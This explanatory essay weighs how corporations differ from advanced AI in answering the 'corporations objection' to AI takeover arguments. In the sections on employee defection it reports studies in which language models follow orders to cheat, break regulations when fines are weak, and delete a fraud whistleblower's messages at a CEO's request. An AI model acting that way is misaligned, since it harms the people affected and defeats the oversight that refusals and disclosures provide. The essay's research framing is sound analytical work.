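# How corporations differ from advanced AI: replies to the corporations objection

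## The corporations objection and what a reply must show

The corporations objection is a reply to the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. If "AI system" is replaced with "corporation" in that argument, nearly every step still sounds plausible. Yet few people believe that corporations will destroy the world or take it over. Either the argument is unsound, or some difference between corporations and advanced AI stops it from applying to corporations. People who worry about AI have proposed many such differences, called disanalogies. For example, corporations depend on employees who can refuse orders, and they make decisions at the pace of human meetings.

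### The argument, and the same argument about corporations

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, stated the objection most fully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The paper begins with the argument she criticizes, which she calls the basic case for existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future). By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The basic case has three steps.

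1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are worth money. Machine learning, which shapes a system by training instead of hand-written rules, may also produce them when nobody intends it, and a system with slightly inconsistent goals is under some pressure to become more consistent.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Most goals give whoever holds them a reason to control everything, and a near miss at human values may lose almost all that people care about. Goals that are useful for a while and deadly later are easy to find. Even if people settled on a good goal, they know no procedure for giving it to a powerful system.
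3. Systems with bad goals will then take the future out of human control. They might do it fast, through new technology, clever scheming or a cycle of self-improvement (an "intelligence explosion"), or slowly, by gathering power and resources.

Grace then applies the same three steps to corporations. A corporation is likely to be goal-directed because goal-directed behavior is profitable. Its goals are likely to be bad because a company that seeks only revenue may prosper for a time and then use its influence to do blatant harm. Such corporations could together take control of the future, either quickly or gradually. The second step hardly changes from the AI version, because Grace's example of a deadly goal there was already "maximize company revenue".

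She admits that "a couple of pieces don't carry over, but they don't seem integral", without naming them. She most likely means the lines about machine learning, which are unchanged in the corporate version and make no sense there. Without them, the first step loses one of its three reasons. The second step is weakened more, because the difficulty of giving an AI system a chosen goal comes partly from the way training works, whereas founders and shareholders can steer a company with charters, contracts and pay, even if these sometimes work badly. The intelligence explosion is also doubtful, as companies show little sign of redesigning the minds that run them. But the third step needs only one of its two routes, and corporations clearly do accumulate money and influence slowly.

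Kuipers (2012) had supplied much of the support for the corporate version ten years earlier, for a different purpose. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, he argued that a large corporation meets the textbook definition of an intelligent agent because it takes in information, makes plans and acts on them. He cited Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence that such an agent is distinct from even its most powerful member. He added that corporations have no natural lifespan, so they can benefit from compound interest over many decades, and that the largest negotiate with most states as equals or better.

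### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to a different case, leads to a false conclusion. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a simple example. Some people reason that AI is dangerous because it will have very large effects on society, and large effects raise the chance of large risks. Worldwide electricity production also has very large effects, but nobody considers power companies an existential risk for that reason. So the size of AI's effects isn't enough to show that AI is dangerous. The comparison shows that something in the argument is wrong or missing, but not which premise is at fault or what was left out.

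The corporate case is less clear-cut than the electrical one. Modern corporations have existed for only a few centuries, so history has not refuted the prediction that they will ruin the future. Grace writes that her corporate argument points to real problems, but that people do not generally consider those problems existentially deadly. A reader who thinks corporations are on course to end the world can comfortably accept both the corporate and AI versions of the argument. Anyone who accepts only the AI version needs to explain how AI differs from corporations.

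Grace foresees three replies: that the people inside a corporation give others some hold over it, that a corporation is not intelligent enough to take over, or that it lacks coherence, meaning that it does not pursue one consistent set of goals. She does not dispute any of these, but she says that anyone who relies on such a difference must add it to the original argument as a premise, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

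Meeting this demand is harder than it looks. Suppose the reply is that corporations are not smart enough. The basic case only required AI systems to be slightly smarter than the best individual human, and large companies easily exceed that level on many tasks. The argument must therefore assume that AI systems will far surpass whole organizations, which is a much stronger claim. Grace has doubts about it, at least for systems only somewhat smarter than people. She points out that the Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, worked on it.

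If corporations are instead not coherent enough, the argument needs AI systems to be more single-minded than companies are, and Grace thinks buyers may prefer systems that are not. An AI system could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without any tendency to remake the universe for Walmart's sake. The reply that corporations consist of humans depends on the premise that AI systems will be deployed to act in the world without going through human staff. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about what people will choose to do, and the basic case as Grace states it does not include it.

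Still, she closes by guessing that enough of the uncertainties could resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. But she does not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. The later list with Young puts the objection even more mildly: the argument also appears to apply to corporations, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". A good disanalogy can provide that explanation.

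### What people use the comparison for

Grace uses corporations to test an argument. Other writers have compared corporations with AI for different purposes, and a difference between corporations and AI that undermines one use of the comparison may not affect another.

Some people find it reassuring. An early post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, made much the same substitution as Grace, with "organizations" in place of AI. In it Luke Muehlhauser, an AI risk researcher, objects that organizations are less versatile than a person and that the brains inside them can grow no larger than a skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The reply is that many organizations have warehouses of computers too. That is true, but it makes the comparison less reassuring, because an organization's past good behavior is weaker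 evidence about machines when more of its intelligence is in its machines.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is a bolder example. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage and great good, mostly within the law. It predicts that boards, which already delegate power, will delegate more of it to computers as computers improve, until machines run the companies and goods become cheap and plentiful. The essay expects these machines to be motivated to serve people, "at least for a while". It also predicts that superintelligent machines will be far more hazardous in the hands of governments, because governments write their own laws. The essay's reassurance therefore depends on the law, and it assumes that law will bind a company run by machines as it binds one run by people.

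Kuipers does not belong in this camp, although he opens by calling the risk of a robot takeover very small. He does not infer that from the record of corporations. He worries about corporations instead, and describes a dark future, which he thinks is avoidable, where they subjugate human beings much as human beings have subjugated the chicken and the dairy cow.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang went further and argued that the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon is far more troubling than the prospect of a ruthless AI. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses Elon Musk's scenario in which an AI told to pick strawberries ends civilization in order to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. He writes that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that machines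 like it already surround us, but "we just call them corporations". He grants that corporations don't operate autonomously and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight, but he objects that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists fear a ruthless AI because ruthlessness is what they know, and that their fear does not reflect a real threat.

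Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts that companies and future AI systems are alike, since both are optimizers that can know what people value and have no incentive to act on it. Everyone at Facebook, he notes, knows that friendships away from the screen matter. But he argues that this likeness is no evidence against future AI, just as the likeness between fusion power plants and stars is no evidence that fusion power is impossible. He also distrusts the diagnosis of projection, because a determined critic can find a resemblance between any theory and the people who hold it. To show how easy this is, he explains black holes as the fantasy of star physicists who suck up university budgets.

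Several commenters on the post answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a lens. They are partly right, since most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang also denies that the feared AI is a real threat, and Alexander's point succeeds against that denial. It fails against Grace, who argues that if a particular set of premises is good enough to condemn AI, it is also good enough to condemn corporations. Her argument doesn't rely on the claim that AI must be safe because it resembles something familiar.

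Others see the control of corporations as a model for controlling AI. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told Axios that most companies are neither good nor evil and simply maximize profits, while rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire. "It will be the same thing for AI," he said, in remarks that The Mary Sue quoted. This argument depends on the comparison more than any other does, because it requires the restraints on corporations to work on AI too. Showing a relevant difference between corporations and AI would therefore weaken LeCun's argument as well as Grace's, though it would leave Chiang's worry about Google untouched. If corporations are safe because of something that AI lacks, we can't rely on it to make AI safe.

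### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that AI could kill everyone, wrote Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a reply that most later ones can start from. It compares corporations with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that corporations far outdo individuals only at work that divides well among many people. Boeing designs a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, would have done little better than its strongest player. A company's staff are also human and might balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. The company faces rivals, governments and trading partners of equal or greater intelligence, and their penalties often fall on executives personally. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, could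 rewrite its own algorithms, think much faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and perhaps gain so long a lead that it no longer needed to bargain with anyone. To the extent that these differences matter, Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to infer from corporations that superintelligence is no more dangerous than they are. He also thinks that calling corporations the real danger derails the discussion unless one first shows that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

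### A test for disanalogies

Some of what Yudkowsky calls potential differences answer Grace much better than others. One is that a paperclip maximizer is actually motivated to kill all opposition. This is true of the imaginary machine by definition. But the second step of the basic case is the claim that real AI systems would have goals of that kind, so anyone who cites this as the difference assumes a large part of what is in dispute.

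A disanalogy answers the objection only if it meets three conditions:

- It is true of corporations, including the largest and worst behaved.
- It is absent from advanced AI.
- It explains, at least in part, why corporations have not been catastrophic.

The test includes the words "at least in part" because corporations may be safe for several reasons at once. If either of two restraints would be enough on its own, a company that escapes one still does no catastrophic harm, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the missing restraint never mattered. Some differences also need to be restated as facts about corporations before the test can apply. For example, "AI systems can copy themselves" becomes "corporations cannot copy themselves."

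Another question is whether the difference would still hold for an automated firm, a company whose workers and managers are AI systems, whoever owns it. In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers and not even human shareholders. He thought this a plausible goal for companies that regard human work purely as a means. A difference that disappears in such a firm can still answer Grace, whose puzzle is about corporations as people know them. But it gives no assurance about later, automated corporations, because they would not differ from AI systems in that way.

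Having a logo is a trivial candidate for a difference between corporations and advanced AI. Nearly all corporations except shell companies have one, so the first condition is more or less met. An AI system needs no logo, even if the company that sells it has one, so on a generous reading the second condition is met too. The third is not, because an oil company that lost its logo would be no more able to seize control of the world and no more inclined to try. The logo would survive automation, since a firm with no people in it can keep its trademark, but the human staff, who figure in almost every serious reply to the objection, would be gone.

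## Employees who can refuse, leak or leave

Yudkowsky's remark that a company's staff might balk at turning everyone into paperclips is a short version of a common reply to the corporations objection. The full argument is that a corporation can act only through people, and a plan that is catastrophic for humanity is catastrophic for those people too, so enough of them would refuse to carry it out, or would expose it, to make it fail. An AI system has no staff who could stop it in this way.

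### What defection requires

An employee can defect by refusing to carry out a plan, exposing it, sabotaging it or leaving. Each requires knowing roughly what the plan is. Someone who refuses also needs some protection against dismissal, and refusing achieves little if a colleague will do the job instead. Someone who exposes a plan needs evidence, and a journalist, regulator or court able to act on it. A saboteur needs access, skill and a way to stay hidden. Someone who leaves needs somewhere to go, and leaving won't stop the plan unless many people do it or those who leave are hard to replace.

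Leaking is the most powerful of the three because one person can be enough to expose a plan. If *n* people know of the plan and each would leak it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is about 18 percent with 20 people and over 99 percent with 500. A plan to take over the world would presumably need far more than 20 people, which is much of the argument's appeal. But the formula holds only if everyone involved understands the plan and decides independently, and neither is a safe assumption in real companies.

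The first premise is already not fully true. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions ride-hailing algorithms that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges, and rent-setting software made by RealPage, which the US Justice Department sued in 2024. Such software can carry out a policy thousands of times without an employee approving each step.

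The second premise holds for a plan that would kill everyone, but it is doubtful for a takeover, because people who work for the winner might expect to benefit.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers some evidence on the third premise, which is about how employees behave. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the firm's management, board or internal controls. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator,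 only 7 percent.

Employees' true share may be higher, since some may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit. But the sample includes only frauds that were discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. It concludes that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. In most of the other cases, an employee presumably knew and kept quiet.

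In the earlier study, 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower included an allegation that the company had fired that person, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many of the whistleblowers said they would not do it again. Financial rewards did encourage employees to report fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where such fraud is common, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protections Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

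Fraud is a poor guide to how people would react to a plan for mass murder, because an accountant who ignores false revenue does not expect to die as a result. If the company were planning to kill everyone, *p* might be close to one for anybody who understood the plan and believed it was real. The fraud cases do show that people often tolerate serious wrongdoing when speaking up would end their careers and staying silent would do them little harm.

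### The tobacco industry

Cigarette companies are a harder case for the argument, because their staff kept making a product that killed enormous numbers of people. In 1954 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up a research committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), Hill had convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (2018) recounts that the companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive, and that Philip Morris conceded part of the point only in 1997.

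Employees and other insiders did eventually defect. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) credits whistleblowers and litigation with releasing the internal documents that proved the companies had known of the dangers and hidden them. The best-known leak came in 1994, forty years after the committee began its work. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, leaked thousands of pages he had copied while working for a law firm that served the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

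Division of labor explains part of the delay. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (2004) describes an experiment in which smoke drifting off a burning cigarette damaged rats' noses more than the smoke a smoker inhales. A consultant whom Philip Morris paid $150,000 a year discussed the results in a letter to its chief scientist. A machine operator or a sales representative would never have seen that letter.

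But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because workers did not leave en masse after the US Surgeon General reported on the health hazards of smoking in 1964. *Tobacco or Healthy Children* (2013) suggests that many workers had a blind spot. The story inside the companies was that the business was thriving, benefited the community and offered good job security. The victims were also strangers who had chosen to smoke and fell ill decades later, and an employee who worried about the danger could choose not to smoke.

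Employees are therefore a much better safeguard against a sudden and shocking plan than against slow, distant or scattered harm. But Grace's third step allows for control to be gained slowly. A company gaining control this way might never ask an employee to do anything worse than ordinary lobbying, marketing or engineering. The defection argument explains fairly well why no corporation has tried to exterminate humanity, but it hardly explains why corporations have not gradually taken over.

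### The revolt at OpenAI

Even where staff have power, they may not use it to make anyone safer. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the nonprofit's stated mission was to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

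The staff had nearly everything that defection requires. They knew what had happened, they had somewhere else to go, and nobody could have replaced them quickly. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Altman returned, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, so the employees did not clearly defeat a safety measure. Still, a board with a formal duty to humanity tried to restrain the company's leader, and the employees overruled it. They used their power to get what they wanted, and their motive could have been loyalty, pay or a sincere belief that Altman was better for the mission.

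Unlike an AI system, every large company today depends on its staff, who can refuse, leak or leave. This probably rules out a company's most blatantly harmful plans, so it partly answers Grace's objection.

### A staff of henchmen

The answer changes if AI systems do the company's work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an AI worker could be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for. A law-following AI serves the principal only within the law, while an AI henchman will break the law whenever that serves the principal, all things considered. A henchman need not be reckless, and the paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would hurt him far more than the time saved would help.

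An AI worker might be a better accomplice than most people. It would have no selfish reason to betray its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. It could even hide its crimes from the principal, who could then deny knowing about them.

Fear of punishment does not restrain an AI worker, because the law does not apply to the worker itself. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden but not an AI one, because the relevant statute covers only persons. Where the state has strong legal immunity, he may have nobody else to sue. An AI henchman's main reason to obey the law is that breaking it might get its principal into trouble.

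O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about governments, and they are unsure when other kinds of employers should have to use law-following AI. The worry about henchmen also applies to companies, although executives generally have less legal immunity than heads of state, so a corporate henchman would more often find that breaking the law is not worth it. But this depends on someone being able to punish the executives afterwards, and a company that had seized power would have little to fear from prosecutors.

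The defection argument relied mainly on employees not wanting to die or take part in something monstrous, rather than on fear of prison. A plague that killed every human being would not infect an AI system, so the first motive has no obvious counterpart in an automated firm. Researchers can test whether AI workers behave as though they, too, are unwilling to take part in something monstrous.

### Do AI agents refuse?

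Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. The basic task was to report a series of die rolls, which paid from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so lying was easy and profitable. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to do the reporting. The agents were 975 other people, who were paid to follow the instructions, and four language models. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 percent.

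The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 percent of it would go to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. Machines still obeyed more often than humans when given instructions written for humans, so the wording did not explain the gap.

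The models became less obedient when the researchers added guardrails (messages that discourage cheating). They tried a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting is dishonest, and an outright ban, and placed each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The guardrails usually did not eliminate cheating. The ban at the end of the request worked best, but a firm that wanted its models to cheat would not add it.

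People were also less honest when they could give a machine a vague goal instead of acting themselves. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15 percent chose full honesty when they could instead set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". An executive who would never write an illegal order may be willing to ask for more profit, and then there is no explicit order for anyone to refuse.

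These experiments had older models play games for small sums. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve newer models in a setting closer to corporate work. The models chose suppliers for a simulated company under an environmental regulation that made the lawful choice nearly twice as expensive. The rate of lawful choices ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models, and it fell sharply under pressure from managers. Weak penalties could also reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a plainly worded rule with no stated penalty, but obeyed only 34 percent of the time once it learned that a small fine was possible and an audit unlikely. A henchman would reason the same way, but the model would not have needed any loyalty to crime, since it had instructions to save money and the fine put a price on breaking the rule.

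In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), sixteen models monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages indicated that an employee had discovered fraud and was lying injured in the basement, and the chief executive asked the model to delete that employee's messages. Twelve models did so in at least half of their ten runs, including seven that did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run. Rivasseau could not rule out that these four models recognized the scenario as a test. The study had no human comparison group, though most office workers probably would not have deleted the messages.

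AI systems do sometimes report wrongdoing. In an experiment in *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a model's rate of disclosure depended heavily on the recipient: 88 percent for the company's board, 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator and 11 percent for landlords. The paper attributes the pattern to the recipients' financial stake in the company. A worker who behaved this way would help expose a dishonest manager but would be almost no help if the board itself were dishonest.

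### Refusal as a design choice

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that nobody has to build AI henchmen. People with bad motives will always exist, but humans design AI agents and can decline to deploy those that would break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that agents in high-stakes uses, above all in government, be designed to follow the law, and in some cases to demand proof of this before deployment. Such agents might be better than human workers, because they have no mortgage or career to lose and the retaliation that deters human whistleblowers would not deter them.

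Rivasseau's four refusing models suggest that AI workers can refuse to take part in crimes, at least flagrant ones. But replacing human employees with AI changes who holds the power to refuse. Human employees have consciences whether or not the company wants them to, while an AI worker's willingness to refuse depends on its developer, any later training and its employer's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand for AI henchmen, because any legal scruple makes a worker less useful from the employer's point of view. Okamoto and colleagues treat a company's choice of model as a decision about whether the company will comply with the law, but a company could also choose a model because it complies less.

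Obedience to the law is also not enough for the defection argument. Selling cigarettes was legal, so a workforce that never broke the law could have made and sold them for as long as people bought them. A slow accumulation of power might also be legal at every step. And if the worry is that AI systems will be misaligned, developers can't be assumed to be able to give them a firm commitment to the law, because the basic case denies that anyone knows how to do that. The reply is therefore much stronger when the danger is wicked executives using obedient AI systems than when the systems have bad goals of their own.

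Developers are also more willing to build AI workers that refuse than ones that leak. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI systems that work inside AI companies channels for reporting misconduct and training in how to use them. It concedes that firms have little incentive to do this, and that false alarms could make genuine reports hard to find. It also quotes the system card, or safety document, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which treats the model's occasional whistleblowing as "unintended behavior". Anthropic's position is understandable, since few customers would want an assistant that might contact the police on weak evidence. But if a worker refuses and tells nobody, its employer can still ask another worker to do the task.

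Human observers could do the reporting instead. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) let 300 people pay to flag dishonest instructions in a die-roll game where cheating took money from a charity. A flag canceled the cheat's gain and gave the money to the charity. People flagged often enough to offset all the extra harm from delegating to AI instead of to humans. This is encouraging for firms where people can still see what executives ask of their machines. A fully automated firm would have no such people unless a law required them.

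### Many copies, one decision

In the formula for leaks, a larger human staff makes a leak more likely because each person is assumed to decide independently. Copies of one AI model are much more likely to make the same choice. Eleven of the sixteen models Rivasseau tested did the same thing in all ten runs, either always deleting messages or never deleting them. Giving the same order to a thousand copies of such a model is little different from giving it to one, so *n* in the formula becomes roughly the number of different models on the staff.

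If a company's workers are all copies of one model, their ability to refuse could be a stronger check than it is with human employees. If the model reliably refuses, the company loses its entire workforce at once. But if the model reliably complies, no copy will resist as an unusually brave human employee might. The outcome depends on a few training decisions, and a flaw in them affects every worker at the same time.

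Copies of a model will not always agree, since they may see different documents or receive differently worded orders. Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 each complied in five of Rivasseau's ten runs. This variation does not necessarily prevent a crime. A company that asks more people to join a crime runs a greater risk that one of them will talk, but if copies refuse and never report, asking more of them only improves the company's chances of finding one that will obey. If a copy refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts give an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the company could then erase the refusals.

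A company could restore some independence by using models from several developers, which would be trained differently and tend to refuse different things. A careful company might do this, much as it might hire an outside auditor, but one with something to hide in its plans would test the models first and choose those that obeyed.

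## Speed, copying and the limits of ability

Even a company whose employees obeyed every order might be unable to take over the world. Yudkowsky's list of differences includes several limits on what corporations can do: they think at human speed, cannot copy their best people, and do badly at work that can't be divided among many people. If advanced AI lacks these limits, one could answer Grace's objection by citing them, without assuming that employees' consciences restrain corporations.

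### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

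Corporations most resemble collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, although Bostrom reserves that term for something much more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

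Bostrom adds that the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different things, but each could eventually produce the others. So a company that cannot think quickly or brilliantly might still build a machine that can, and several companies are trying to do this.

### Throughput and latency

Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes. A disk sent by post has high throughput and high latency, because it carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. An old dial-up connection delivers its first bit almost at once but sends the rest slowly, so both its latency and its throughput are low.

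Corporations resemble the disk. They get through far more work than any individual, but they cannot make a decision that needs human thought faster than a human can think, and the decision usually has to pass through several people in turn. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as fast as anyone else would, but the company's intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out. When nobody has prepared for a problem, the company must either rely on one person's quick reaction or wait for the organization to work out a response.

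Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, shows why hiring more people doesn't fix this. If a fraction *p* of a task can be split among *n* workers, and the rest must happen in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose that 90 percent of a task can be split among workers. Ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it more than 10 times as fast. The formula leaves out the time that workers spend coordinating, so real teams do worse.

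Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but companies mostly use extra staff to do more work rather than to finish the same work sooner. Gustafson's law covers that case. If only one person can work during a tenth of the schedule and a thousand people work in parallel for the rest, they complete about 900 times as much as one person would. The same company can therefore be hundreds of times as productive as an individual while finishing a given task less than ten times as fast.

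Trading firms are a partial exception to the claim that corporations are slow. A commenter on Benthall's *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* pointed out that high-frequency traders are already limited by the speed of light. These firms react faster than humans can, though only for narrow decisions that people set up in advance. The limit on a corporation's speed comes from its human staff rather than the corporate form, so it weakens wherever software takes over a decision.

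AI systems should be much less limited in speed than corporations. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons. An AI would not necessarily get things done ten million times faster, because Amdahl's law applies to machines too. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, even instantaneous thought would speed it up only tenfold. Grace similarly imagines AI science being "lightning fast" only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

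Companies' slowness helps explain why none has seized power suddenly, since it gives others time to notice and respond. It is a much weaker explanation for why none has taken over gradually, because a company can accumulate money and influence for decades without needing to react quickly.

### The best of many ideas

Some tasks, such as thinking of a strategy, can barely be divided among people. A group can still do better than an individual by having everyone propose an idea and choosing the best one. How much this helps depends on how the quality of ideas varies.

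Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of *n* independent draws lies above the mean, on average. In standard deviations, the distance is approximately

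(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

This comes to 0.56 for two people, 2.50 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the expected best idea scores about 111, 150 and 165 respectively. Going from a hundred people to a thousand multiplies the brainpower by ten but raises the expected best score by only 15 points.

Real companies do worse for two reasons. Colleagues read the same reports and often went to the same universities, so their ideas are correlated. The person who has to recognize the best idea, usually a manager, also has imperfect judgment. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen idea when a company has one of these problems. In the third column, any two people's ideas have a correlation of 0.5. In the fourth, the ideas are independent, but the manager's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality.

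| People | Independent ideas, perfect judgment | Correlated ideas | Imperfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 100 million | 214 | 181 | 157 |

A thousand people whose ideas are correlated do worse than a hundred whose ideas are independent. A thousand people whose ideas are judged poorly do about as well as a dozen whose ideas are judged perfectly. A single mind whose average idea scored 165 would match the thousand even if their ideas were independent and judged perfectly.

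The model assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, as may be true of inventions and start-ups, large groups gain more from searching. The points are also arbitrary units, and in a competitive market a slightly better strategy might win everything. The model supports the claim that adding people brings diminishing returns, but we can't use it to judge how dangerous a strategy of quality 165 would be.

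A 1999 online chess game offers a rough test of whether a large group can match one stronger player. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote. Four young experts recommended moves to them, and they also ran chess programs and pooled their analysis on a forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves. At move 54 one of the experts, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have held the draw, as later computer analysis confirmed. The crowd didn't recognize it as the better move and followed another expert, Irina Krush, whose advice it had taken on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and her move lost. The contest was not entirely fair, since Kasparov had advisers and was reading the forum.

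Later crowds have had mixed results. In 2025 more than 143,000 people, with five coaches, drew with the world number one, Magnus Carlsen (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). They nearly ruined their position on the fifth move, when 35 percent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, only 700 votes fewer than the move they played. The year before, Viswanathan Anand had beaten around 70,000 people (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). In these three games, the crowds played about as well as a champion or a little worse. They were also slow, partly because voting takes time. The 32-move Carlsen game took six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025).

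A company could beat Carlsen with a chess program, but then the program would be doing the thinking.

Human judgment also limits which ideas a company will use. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, but AlphaGo won the game. If someone at a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the company's experts would probably have rejected it.

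Companies can get around this ceiling when they can test an idea without understanding it. A retailer can try two prices and keep the one that earns more. But some tests are expensive, as when a rocket explodes, and a plan to take over the world would be very hard to try out on a small scale.

### Why companies copy badly

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks why copies of the best company haven't taken over every industry, given that some companies are far more efficient than others and the gaps persist for a long time. His answer is that evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and companies lack the third. They vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot replicate themselves. Even a division that a large company spins off may have none of the parent's "secret sauce". Yudkowsky made the same argument in *No Evolutions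 for Corporations or Nanodevices*, writing that much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers and that chief executives cannot be copied.

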